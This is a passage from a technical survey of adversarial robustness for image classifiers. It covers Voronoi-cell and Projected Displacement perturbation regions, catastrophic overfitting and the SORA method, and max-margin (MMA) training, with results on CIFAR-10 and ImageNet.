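Unlike a uniform ball, an other-class cell depends on the neighbours' labels. Suppose the two-neighbour example also includes a training example at (0.4, 0) that belongs to the same class as x but is mislabelled. It adds the constraint δ₁ ≤ 0.2, which removes the part of the cell where δ₁ is between 0.2 and 1. The mislabelled example also has its own cell, in which the model is trained to predict the wrong label.

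Duplicates with conflicting labels, which occur once in SVHN, behave differently. Because z − x = 0, the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, so neither copy limits the other and both get the same region with different labels. Removing suspicious examples before computing the walls would help in both situations. Sitawarin and colleagues mention two proposals to make nearest-neighbour classifiers more robust by pruning ambiguous examples. With Voronoi constraints, however, pruning could also remove correctly labelled examples close to another class, which look ambiguous but ought to determine the walls.

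The claim that the method needs no maximum perturbation size is also doubtful for ℓ2 cells. Ninety flat walls can restrict at most 90 independent directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a perturbation can grow in at least 2,982 independent directions without crossing a wall. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels, the number is at least 694. On PLANES in codimension 500, every training example is zero in 499 of the 502 coordinates, so even the full Voronoi cells are unbounded in those 499 directions.

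In these directions, only the valid pixel range and the number and size of the attack steps limit the perturbation, unless the gradient also has a component towards a wall of the cell. Doubling the number of steps may double the length of many perturbations, much as doubling ε would. The user therefore still chooses a maximum size indirectly, and should report the number and size of the steps along with the cell. Kim and colleagues make the limit explicit by intersecting the half-spaces with a ball of radius ε.

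## Limiting Voronoi-type regions by distance or direction

The Voronoi-epsilon region of Kim and colleagues is the part of an example's Voronoi cell that lies within a distance ε of the example:

R(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δ‖ < ‖x + δ − z‖ for every other example z}.

Kim and colleagues designed it to measure robust accuracy, not for training. The strict inequality keeps the regions of different examples apart at any ε, so an unperturbed example never counts as an adversarial version of another. A larger ε also no longer forces a model to give up clean accuracy on these examples to gain robust accuracy. In their toy data, the regions of (1, 1) and (2, 1) both end at the line halfway between the points, even when ε = 1.

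Earlier proposals avoided the same conflict by allowing only perturbations that don't change an ideal classifier's prediction. In practice, a trained reference model has to replace the ideal classifier, and Kim and colleagues object that the measured robustness then depends on which model is chosen. Their own region is defined using only a set of examples and a distance.

### When the region differs from a ball

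If ε is less than half the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, the whole ε-ball around x lies in the cell of x. For any point x′ in the ball and any other example z, the distances from x′ to x and to z add up to at least the distance from x to z, which is more than 2ε. Since x′ is within ε of x, it must be more than ε from z, so it is closer to x than to z. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two examples, this holds for every example, and the Voronoi-epsilon region is the uniform ball.

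In the common benchmarks CIFAR-10 and MNIST, images of different classes are far enough apart that the Voronoi boundaries between them never cut an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 in CIFAR-10 or 0.3 in MNIST. A closer example of the same class may cut off part of the ball, but that part then belongs to an example with the same label, so no conflict is removed. The altered MNIST digits that people read as other digits therefore stay in the region.

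At larger radii, an attack must account for every neighbour whose boundary with x cuts the ball, and only examples within 2ε of x can do so. If there are too many of these, Kim and colleagues use the m nearest to construct two simpler regions, one larger than the true region and one smaller. The larger region is the ball of radius ε, limited only by the boundaries with those m neighbours. The smaller region uses the same boundaries but reduces the ball's radius to just under half the distance to neighbour m + 1, so that no omitted neighbour's boundary can cut it. Robust accuracy in the larger and smaller regions gives lower and upper bounds, respectively, on the true value.

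With x = (0, 0), neighbours at (2, 0) and (2, 2), ε = 2 and m = 1, the larger region is a disc of radius 2 cut off at δ₁ = 1. It wrongly includes (0.9, 1.7), which is closer to (2, 2) than to x. The smaller region has a radius just under 1.41 and omits (−1.8, 0), which belongs to the true region.

A real attack may not find the worst perturbation. The upper bound still holds, because every successful perturbation in the smaller region also lies in the true region. The lower bound may fail, because the attack can miss adversarial examples in the larger region. Kim and colleagues illustrate their regions with points in the plane and report no robust accuracies for real data.

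### Nearest-neighbour classification on old and new data

As ε grows without limit, the Voronoi-epsilon regions grow into the full cells, which together cover every point that has a single nearest example. Kim and colleagues prove that the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is optimal in this limit. It returns the label of x throughout the cell of x, because x is the nearest example to every point there, so its robust accuracy is 100%. Any other classifier that reaches 100% must also return the label of x throughout that cell, so it can differ from the nearest-neighbour classifier only at points with more than one nearest example. In the ℓ∞ norm these points can fill large regions, where the theorem does not determine the label.

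The same reasoning applies to a small ball around x. If its radius is less than half the smallest distance between training examples, x is the nearest example to every point in the ball, so a model that is robust there agrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Kim and colleagues conclude that many defences behave like this classifier close to the training data without their designers realising it.

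The theorem holds only for the examples that define the cells. With random training labels, the nearest-neighbour classifier would still have 100% robust accuracy on the training examples, provided no two coincide, but its accuracy on new data would be no better than chance. A new input falls into the cell of some training example, but the definition of the cells doesn't guarantee that the two have the same label.

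Computing the cells from the test set does not solve this problem. The theorem would then favour a classifier that copies the test labels, which no model has during training. A model may also look more robust on a larger test set, because each added example can only shrink the regions of the others. Kim and colleagues consider it unimportant in practice that their measure is defined only for a fixed set of examples, but two laboratories could compare results only if they used the same set.

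### Regions for a whole distribution

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define similar regions without reference to a sample. They consider two classes and any distance ρ. Each input has some probability of belonging to either class, and the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible, returns the more probable class. For an input x, let S be the set of all inputs in the distribution for which the other class is at least as probable. The region of x is

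V(x) = {x′ : ρ(x, x′) < ρ(x′, S)},

where ρ(x′, S) is the distance from x′ to the nearest point of S. This is the other-class cell, with every possible input of the other class in place of the sampled ones. Inputs for which both classes are equally probable get no region beyond themselves.

The neighbourhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier extends the Bayes optimal labels to inputs outside the distribution by copying the label of the nearest point inside it. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that this classifier is robust on all the regions V(x) without any loss of accuracy. They also prove that no other classifier can match the accuracy of the Bayes optimal one while being robust on a strictly larger region around every input. A classifier may still have larger regions around some inputs if its regions are smaller around others, so the optimum is not unique.

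To study learning from samples, they shrink the regions with a factor κ between 0 and 1, requiring ρ(x, x′) < κρ(x′, S). A learning method is neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, its robust accuracy on the shrunken regions approaches the Bayes optimal classifier's accuracy as the sample grows.

The consistency of a nearest-neighbour method depends on k, the number of neighbours that vote on each label. Ordinary consistency, which concerns only accuracy, requires k to grow without limit while k/n falls to zero, where n is the sample size. Neighbourhood consistency also requires k to grow faster than log n, because a robust classifier must give the right label everywhere in a region, and with few votes a chance cluster of unusual labels somewhere in the region gives a wrong majority. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that slower growth fails for inputs spread evenly between 0 and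 1, where an input x has the positive label with probability x. A single neighbour, the optimal choice on Kim and colleagues' training data, is therefore too few when labels are noisy.

Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into boxes and take a vote in each, can fail even with unlimited data, because boxes outside the distribution never receive votes. Kernel classifiers, which give nearby examples more weight, succeed if the weights fall off faster than any power of the distance and their range shrinks slowly enough. The results of a small test on artificial circles with 20% wrong labels were consistent with this. Robust accuracy approached the maximum of 80% for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with exponential weights, whereas only clean accuracy approached it with polynomial weights. Each result averages three trials with 20 test points, so the test can confirm only the general pattern.

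The factor κ also keeps the region bounded, whereas a Voronoi cell can extend without limit in directions without neighbours. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest point of the other class. By the triangle inequality, the shrunken region contains the ball of radius κD/(1 + κ) around x and lies inside the ball of radius κD/(1 − κ). With κ = 0.5, these radii are D/3 and D. In the ℓ2 norm, each point of the other class limits the region to a ball that contains x but is not centred on it. If D = 3 and κ = 0.5, the ball for the nearest point extends a distance of 1 from x towards that point and 3 in the opposite direction. The region is the intersection of these balls, so it is also convex.

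Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use these regions only to measure robustness, and nobody can compute S for real data. A practical version would replace S with the training examples of other classes and choose one κ for the whole dataset instead of one ε. Mislabelled neighbours would then affect its regions just as they affect other-class cells.

### Projected Displacement

Projected Displacement, proposed by Muthukumar and colleagues, limits how far a perturbation may go in the directions that lead to other classes, rather than how far it may go overall. They call a unit vector u an unsafe direction at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The normalizing distance g(x, u) is how far x can move along u before that happens. The score of a perturbation δ is the largest value of ⟨δ, u⟩/g(x, u) over all unsafe directions, or zero if none of these values is positive. This is the largest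 fraction of the distance to a class boundary that δ covers in any unsafe direction.

With the exact normalizing distances, any perturbation that changes the true label scores more than 1. The region of perturbations with a score of at most 1 therefore preserves all labels, and a classifier can be robust on it without making errors. Computing it would require knowing the true label of every possible input, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. Each training image z of another class supplies the unsafe direction u = (z − x)/‖z − x‖₂. The label must change somewhere between x and z, so the true normalizing distance is at most ‖z − x‖₂. They multiply this upper limit by a factor β, and the score becomes

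PD(x, δ) = the largest value over z of max(⟨δ, z − x⟩, 0) / (β‖z − x‖₂²).

The region consists of all perturbations with a score of at most T, which means that every z used in the score imposes the constraint

⟨δ, z − x⟩ ≤ βT‖z − x‖₂².

The wall of an ℓ2 Voronoi cell has the same form, with ‖z − x‖₂²/2 on the right, so the two coincide when βT = 1/2. Muthukumar and colleagues choose β = 1/2, which gives the walls of the other-class cell at a threshold of T = 1. Normalizing by the full distance to z (β = 1) would give the same walls at T = 1/2. Only the product βT matters, because each wall crosses the line from x to z at that fraction of the distance. Changing T therefore scales the whole region in proportion.

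The region would be exactly the other-class cell if every training image of another class contributed a wall. For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues select 50 images per class, which gives 49,950 walls. They start with a random image of the class and repeatedly add the one least similar to those already selected. The selection is the same for every x and covers the variety within each class, but it may omit the images closest to x, whose walls would matter most. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the ten nearest images from each class.

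To guard against omissions, Muthukumar and colleagues select enough images that replacing any training image with one of another class scores above 1. On ImageNet, 20 per class were enough. This keeps training images of other classes out of the region, but not images that closely resemble them. The score grows in proportion to the perturbation, so if replacing x with an omitted image scores 1.1, a blend of 90% that image and 10% x scores 0.99 and stays in the region, whereas a blend with a selected image can contain at most 50% of it.

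### Returning a perturbation to the region

The region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex and the projection methods for ℓ2 cells apply. Rescaling returns a perturbation to the region with the least computation. When the score PD(x, δ) exceeds T, the attack multiplies δ by T/PD(x, δ).

Muthukumar and colleagues also describe a greedy procedure, which they call an exact projection. It repeatedly projects the perturbation onto the wall it has crossed by the greatest distance. Unlike Dykstra's algorithm, it does not store and add back earlier corrections, so it may miss the nearest point. In the earlier example with neighbours at (2, 0) and (2, 2), it moves the perturbation (3, 1.5) to (0.75, 1.25) instead of the nearest point, (1, 1). Rescaling gives (1, 0.5), which is slightly closer to (3, 1.5) than the greedy result is (2.24 compared with 2.26).

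### Safe and unsafe changes on ImageNet

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the score separates harmless changes from harmful ones. They made the harmless changes by applying 30 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to 5,000 validation images, and the harmful ones by replacing one validation image with another of a different class. They compared the score with each change's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lengths and with DreamSim, a neural network trained to match human judgements of similarity.

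Any ℓ∞ limit low enough to exclude the replacements also excluded many harmless corruptions. With either Projected Displacement or DreamSim, a limit could exclude the replacements and still keep most of the corruptions. The values for a lionfish photograph, with each corruption at the strongest of its five settings, show this advantage and its exceptions.

| Change to the photograph | ℓ∞ length | Projected Displacement | DreamSim |
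|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

Noise and replacement have almost the same ℓ∞ length but very different scores. Brightness, fog and snow exceed the threshold of 1, probably because they change large areas of the picture together, as switching to another photograph often does. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that strong weather and digital corruptions remove much of the information in an image, but a brighter lionfish is still recognisable. Raising the threshold above 2.53 would admit all these corruptions and exclude the replacement, but it would also place every wall beyond the other-class image that defines it.

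*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, gives scores for four changes of equal ℓ∞ length to the rose hip photograph. Saturation scores 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and the change to another class 3.16. The order is right, but a threshold of 1 would exclude the blurred photograph.

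Random noise scores low because, in a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so typically only about 1/388 of the noise's length points along a given unsafe direction. The high dimension also leaves the region unbounded. With 49,950 walls, at least 100,578 independent directions have no wall, and a perturbation along them scores zero at any length. A score of zero therefore shows only that a perturbation avoids the directions of the selected images.

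Replacing the whole image is also an easy test of harmful changes, because by definition it scores at least 2 whenever the new image is among those selected. Changing a small part of the picture, as when the goldfinch became a pineapple, would be a harder test. For pictures with a clear main object, Muthukumar and colleagues propose a variant that counts only that object's pixels, as outlined by an automatic segmentation model. In the lionfish photograph, it raises the motion blur score from 0.43 to 1.29. Another variant raises the scores of changes towards similar classes, such as from one breed of hound to another.

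### Tests of existing robust models

Muthukumar and colleagues then measured the robust accuracy of six published ImageNet models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. To keep the Projected Displacement region bounded, they intersected it with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255. They ran AutoAttack in the ball and projected the resulting adversarial examples onto the Projected Displacement region.

| Model | Robust accuracy in the ball | After projection |
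|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

Muthukumar and colleagues take the higher accuracies as a sign that the new constraint removes unsafe perturbations, but their threshold makes this doubtful. They used 16/255, or about 0.063, for both the score and the ball, which places each wall only 3% of the way to the other image. A blend of 95% of the original and 5% of a selected image scores at least 0.1, so it falls outside the region, although no one would label it differently. No pixel changes by more than 0.05, so the blend always lies in the ℓ∞ ball. The constraint therefore removes many safe perturbations.

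At the theoretically recommended threshold of 1, the constraint might have had almost no effect in such a small ball. For example, if an image z differs from x by 0.3 in every colour value, no perturbation in the ball scores above 0.42. The constraint needed the lower threshold to make a difference, but the region defined by that threshold is no longer close to the other-class cell.

Accuracy also rose because of the attack. AutoAttack searched the ball, ignoring the second constraint, and its results were projected onto the smaller region only once, at the end. That projection can undo a successful attack even if the region contains another adversarial example. An attack that returned to the intersection after every step could find such examples. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the region often give lower accuracy. The change in ranking, with XCiT-L12 overtaking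 ViT-S-ConvStem, may therefore reflect how often the attacks still worked after projection rather than how robust the models are.

Muthukumar and colleagues did not train a model on Projected Displacement regions, but they invite others to develop training methods and stronger attacks. Computation would not be an obstacle on CIFAR-10, where 50 images from each of the nine other classes give 450 walls and about 1.4 million multiplications per attack step. On ImageNet, each step would take about 7.5 billion multiplications per image, comparable to a pass through a mid-sized network. Training would need a limit on perturbation length, because the region is unbounded in most directions. With βT = 1/2 and an ℓ2 ball as that limit, the training region would be the Voronoi-epsilon region of Kim and colleagues, except that only the selected images from other classes would contribute walls.

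## Why large regions are hard to train on and how gradual growth helps

Voronoi-type regions and long ellipsoids often contain larger perturbations than the usual ball. Larger perturbations make training harder because the inner attack may miss the worst point in the region, and the optimiser may fail to find a useful model even when the attack works. Both problems depend on how smooth the model is on the region, meaning how little its loss and the gradient of that loss change from one point to another.

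One part of this definition can hold without the other. A loss that rises steeply but in a straight line has a constant gradient, so a single step finds the worst point. A model that returns the same output for every input has a perfectly smooth loss but is useless. Evidence that a model is smooth is therefore not evidence that it is accurate, or vice versa.

### How a curved loss misleads the attack

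Suppose that a two-class model has the following loss when a perturbation moves an image a distance t in the direction of the gradient, with t between 0 and 8:

L(t) = 0.1 + 0.8t − 0.1t².

The loss is 0.1 at t = 0, rises to 1.7 at t = 4 and falls back to 0.1 at t = 8. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the model is wrong whenever the loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so it is wrong for t between about 0.8 and 7.2.

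The one-step attack FGSM finds a positive slope at t = 0 and steps all the way to t = 8. The model classifies that point correctly, so the attack fails. An attack with steps of 2 reaches the worst point, t = 4, after two steps. With steps of 3, it jumps back and forth between 3 and 6, however long it runs. Croce and Hein observed the same problem on real networks. With a fixed step size, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

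If the region ended at t = 2, the slope would stay positive throughout, and one step of 2 would find the worst point. So the same model can be smooth enough for a one-step attack in a small region but too curved for one in a large region.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measure how much the gradient turns. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine similarity between the gradient before a step and the gradient after it. It equals 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular. Let g be the gradient at the start, H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, and αv a step of size α in the direction v. For small steps,

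1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h‖₂²,

where h is the part of Hv/‖g‖₂ perpendicular to g. If the curvature stays the same, doubling the step makes this misalignment four times as large. The approximation breaks down for long steps, so it gives a trend and not a forecast for any particular radius.

PertAlign also detects only changes in direction. On the curve above, it stays at 1 until t = 4, even though the slope keeps weakening over that range, and then drops to −1.

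### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack can produce curves of this kind. In catastrophic overfitting, a model's accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero, while its accuracy against the one-step attack used in training rises. Teymourian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 83.8% on clean images and 69.7% under FGSM, but 0.01% under ten-step PGD. A slightly different network was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images.

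In tests at other radii, FGSM left the model with an accuracy of 38.2% at 3/255 but 91.3% at 5/255, so the longer step did less damage than the shorter one, as on the example curve. The model had learned to lower its loss near the points where the training attack usually landed, but the loss closer to the image stayed high. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting.

The collapse can happen within a single pass through the data. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. This drop is direct evidence about smoothness because PertAlign compares gradients, not predictions. PertAlign also requires almost no extra computation, since training already computes both gradients.

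Training with multi-step attacks largely prevents the problem, but ten-step PGD needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, while FGSM needs two of each. The remedies for one-step training therefore change where the single step lands. An earlier method, FGSM-CKPT, tries several fractions of the full step and trains on the one with the lowest accuracy. This requires extra forward passes.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the best step from the gradients. If the loss along the step is a quadratic curve and r is the slope after a trial step α divided by the slope before it, the highest loss lies at

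α* = α / (1 − r).

On the example curve, a trial step of 2 lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.4, so r = 0.5 and α* = 4, which is exactly where the curve peaks. If r is 1 or more, the curve is not bending downwards, and SORA takes its maximum step of 2ε.

The practical version is a cruder one that replaces the numerator with a constant, averages r over earlier batches and uses one α* for every image in the next batch. It then draws the change to each colour value at random between zero and α*. The step size therefore changes during training but is not adapted to individual examples.

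The paper also compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10 as the training radius grows. ATAS adapts its steps to the size of the gradient, MultiGrad combines gradients from several points, and N-FGSM adds strong random noise before the step. Robust accuracy here is the percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training radius.

| Method | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
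|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 87.3 | 41.9 | 83.9 | 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 80.6 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 79.1 | 48.7 | 61.2 | 29.2 |
| SORA | 79.9 | 48.6 | 67.7 | 27.1 |

(For MultiGrad at 8/255, the original table has 43.3%. That is its AutoAttack score elsewhere in the paper, where its PGD accuracy is 48.2%, so the lower figure is probably a slip.)

At 8/255 all four methods work. At 16/255 MultiGrad collapses completely and ATAS nearly does, with results that vary widely between training runs. SORA and N-FGSM both avoid the collapse. SORA's clean accuracy is 6.5 percentage points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy is 2.1 points lower. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA scores 43.8% and N-FGSM 44.0%, while a network trained with ten-step PGD scores 46.2%. The comparison at 16/255 measures robust accuracy only with PGD, so the true values may be lower.

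Both methods can train on perturbations outside the ball of radius ε. SORA first shifts each colour value by up to ε and can then move it by another 2ε. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε and then a step of ε. At a nominal radius of 16/255, a single colour value can therefore change by as much as 48/255. This may partly explain why the two methods keep working, and it means the methods in the table do not all use the same perturbation region.

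The experiments support SORA's adaptive step most strongly on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. Removing the adaptive step there lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step lengths lowered it by only 0.2 points. But Teymourian and colleagues also chose SORA's settings on PathMNIST, which gives it an advantage on that dataset. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always used its maximum step, so the step size hardly adapted. Halving N-FGSM's standard step size raised its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points.

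One-step training was still a compromise on PathMNIST. Under AutoAttack, SORA scored 35.5%, training with two-step PGD 40.8% and training with ten-step PGD 50.7%.

### Models with nearly constant output

A stronger attack does not prevent the other failure. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network with multi-step PGD in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 24/255. The network reached only 10.9% clean accuracy and about 10% robust accuracy at almost every radius they tested. A model that always returned the same class would score 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

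A very small example shows how a large radius can make constant output the best solution. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, consider two training examples on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance γ from it and with different labels. Let v be the unit vector towards the positive example. A linear classifier with weights w takes the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, and its worst-case loss in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε is

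f(−γ⟨v, w⟩ + ε‖w‖₂),

where f is an increasing function.

If ε is less than γ, the expression in brackets equals −(γ − ε)‖w‖₂ when w points along v. Increasing ‖w‖₂ then lowers the loss, and training finds a classifier that is correct on both balls. If ε is greater than γ, the expression is at least (ε − γ)‖w‖₂ for every w, so the loss is lowest at w = 0, where the model's output no longer depends on the input.

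Training also becomes slower before that point. Suppose γ is now the largest margin any linear classifier can achieve on a dataset. Charles and colleagues prove that adversarial training by gradient descent reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps at most polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). With γ = 1, 1/(γ − ε) is 2 for ε = 0.5, 10 for ε = 0.9 and 100 for ε = 0.99. The result is an upper bound, so training may be faster in practice. The inner attack on a linear classifier finds the worst point exactly, so the bound's growth is not due to missed worst points.

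Training on CIFAR-10 probably fails because a new network trained at the full radius gets stuck giving the same output for every image. The network has enough capacity to do better, since the same training method reached 58.4% clean accuracy when Ding and colleagues raised the radius gradually to 24/255. Conflicting labels are not the cause either, because balls of this radius around differently labelled training images do not overlap.

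*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Chen Liu and co-authors, 2020) found that a large ε makes the gradients small in the poor region where training begins, so the model has difficulty leaving it (as reported by Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024, in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*). Large radii may also lead to sharper minima, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss considerably. These findings concern how the loss changes with the model's parameters, whereas smoothness as defined here concerns how it changes with the input, and a model can have one property without the other.

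### Training at the distance to the boundary

Ding and colleagues proposed max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, to avoid having to choose a radius. For each correctly classified example, it trains on the shortest successful perturbation δ*, the smallest change that makes the model wrong. The length of δ* is the example's margin d. The aim is to minimise

Σ max(0, d_max − d) + β Σ L,

where the first sum runs over the correctly classified examples and the second over the misclassified ones. L is an ordinary classification loss and β sets its weight. Once an example's margin reaches d_max, MMA stops trying to enlarge it.

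A margin is the result of a search, so training cannot differentiate it in the usual way. Ding and colleagues show that it doesn't have to. If the model's loss at x + δ* falls, the boundary moves away from x. For a smooth loss and an ℓ2 margin,

∇d = −∇L(x + δ*) / s,

where both gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters and s is the slope of the loss at the boundary, per unit of distance in the input. (The paper prints its general formula without the minus sign, but the method relies on it.) In the two-feature example used to explain PGD, the score falls by 5 per unit of distance and the margin is 0.08. An update that raises the score at the boundary point by 0.05 extends the margin by about 0.01.

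The search for δ* has two stages. PGD first finds a perturbation within the radius stored for the example. The search then looks for the boundary along the line from x through the perturbed point. If PGD changed the prediction, the boundary lies between x and that point. Otherwise, the search continues outwards, up to a fixed maximum. It repeatedly halves the interval to locate the boundary, then stores the resulting length as the starting radius for the next search on that example.

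In the two-feature example, one iteration of PGD with radius 0.10 reached (0.08, 0.06), where the model was wrong. Along the line to that point, the score falls by 4.8 per unit of length, so the search finds the boundary at a distance of 0.40/4.8 = 0.083. This is slightly more than the true margin of 0.080 because PGD has not yet found the best direction.

A curved loss can cause much larger errors. If the attack landed at t = 8 on the curve above, where the model is correct, the search would continue outwards and miss the boundary at 0.8.

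Ding and colleagues also found that a loss can be too flat for PGD to search well. For 50 training and 50 test images, they plotted the loss along the line between the image and an unsuccessful perturbation, which shows directly how much the loss varies over the region. Training with the MMA loss alone gave flatter curves than ordinary PGD training, and PGD became worse at finding δ*. Here less variation made training worse, so they gave the loss on unperturbed images a third of the total weight, which made the curves steeper again.

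### A radius below or above the margin

The same paper explains what a fixed radius does to the margin. Let the loss now be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so that it is negative for a correct answer and zero at the boundary. Let ρ be the highest loss in the ball of radius ε before an update, and D the length of the shortest perturbation with a loss of at least ρ. If the update lowers the highest loss in the ball, reaching ρ takes a longer perturbation than before, so D increases. What this does for the margin depends on ε:

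- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and D is the margin itself, so the margin grows.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ is at most zero. A perturbation reaches ρ no later than it reaches the boundary, so D is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises this bound.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is at least zero and D is an upper bound on the margin. Raising an upper bound does not guarantee a larger margin.

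Suppose the loss at distance t is t − 5, which gives a margin of 5, and ε = 8. The highest loss in the ball is 3. An update that changes the loss to 0.4t − 1.2 lowers the highest loss to 2, which improves the training objective. The distance at which the loss reaches 3 grows from 8 to 10.5, but the margin shrinks from 5 to 3.

With ε = 3, an update could also reduce the margin, for example from 5 to 4. But it could not reduce it below 3, because the highest loss in the ball was already negative and the update lowered it further. This lower limit protects the robustness that training has already achieved, but it does not exist when the radius is above the margin.

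It helps to start training with a small radius, because most margins are close to zero at first and a large radius would exceed nearly all of them. More examples can achieve margins that match a small radius, and the radius can grow as their margins do.

The theorem supports this strategy but doesn't prove that it works. It concerns a single example and assumes the update succeeds, whereas a real update changes the margins of all examples at once. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the result is only approximate and requires ε to be no larger than a smoothed version of the margin, which is slightly smaller than the margin itself.

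### Results of MMA and the later test with AutoAttack

Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during training with ℓ2 perturbations. They estimated each margin with a strong attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. After PGD training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, while some had margins well above 2.5. After MMA training with d_max = 3, 20.4% had margins below 0.05. Fixed-radius training had enlarged margins that were already large and left many small ones unchanged, as the theorem allows.

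For ℓ∞ perturbations, they tested each model with 320 PGD attacks per image, most of them computed on other models. The table shows accuracy in percent. The number after each name is the training radius or d_max, in units of 1/255. "Growing" means the radius rose from zero to its final value over 50 epochs.

| Model | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 | 85.1 | 46.5 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
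| PGD, 16 | 68.9 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| PGD, 24 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| PGD, growing to 16 | 70.7 | 47.0 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| PGD, growing to 24 | 58.4 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 9.7 |
| MMA, 12 | 88.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| MMA, 32 | 84.4 | 47.2 | 18.9 | 4.8 |

MMA is far less sensitive to d_max than PGD training is to its radius. Raising d_max from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by about four points, while raising the PGD radius from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16. The MMA model with d_max = 32 had almost the same clean accuracy as the PGD model trained at 8/255 and was clearly more robust at 16/255. TRADES, which trains a model to give similar outputs for an image and its perturbed version, was more robust than this MMA model at 8/255 (52.9% accuracy) and about as robust at 16/255 (18.2%).

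Ding and colleagues ran SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradients, on 100 test images to check whether their other attacks had missed any adversarial examples. SPSA found none for the images on which PGD had failed. This was reasonable evidence at the time, but AutoAttack later gave a different result.

Fakorede and colleagues compared MMA with standard adversarial training on a larger network at ε = 8/255. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy.

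| Attack | MMA | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| PGD with the CW loss | 57.6 | 55.0 |
| SPSA | 59.9 | 61.1 |
| AutoAttack | 44.5 | 51.9 |

The CW loss is the highest wrong score minus the true score. MMA looks slightly better than standard training under both versions of PGD, but it is 7.4 points worse under AutoAttack. The standard model drops about four points from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack, while the MMA model drops nearly 13. SPSA does not reveal the weakness here either, which explains why the check in the original paper was reassuring.

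A loss surface that hinders PGD would fit this pattern, and Ding and colleagues had seen that MMA could produce one. But the AutoAttack figure combines four attacks, so it does not establish the cause. Fakorede and colleagues also trained MMA with their own learning rate and batch size and were promoting a competing method, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The larger margins in the original paper come from ℓ2 training and a different attack, and AutoAttack has not been shown to contradict them. However, the claim that MMA gives better ℓ∞ robustness than standard training at 8/255 does not hold in this comparison.

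### Growth schedules shared by all examples

Growing the radius on one schedule for all examples is easier to implement than searching for each example's margin. It is a form of curriculum training, in which a model learns from easy cases before hard ones, because a smaller radius makes every example easier. Ding and colleagues' schedule increases the radius by the same amount in each of the first 50 epochs, which is about 0.5/255 per epoch for a final radius of 24/255.

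The benefit of gradual growth depends on the final radius. At 24/255, the model works with gradual growth but learns nothing without it. At 16/255, gradual growth raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers robust accuracy at that radius by one point. At 8/255, the results with and without it are nearly the same. Gradual growth therefore helps a model get past a failure at the start of training, but does little for a model that would have trained successfully anyway. Longer training can also make a large fixed radius work, as it did on MNIST at 0.4.

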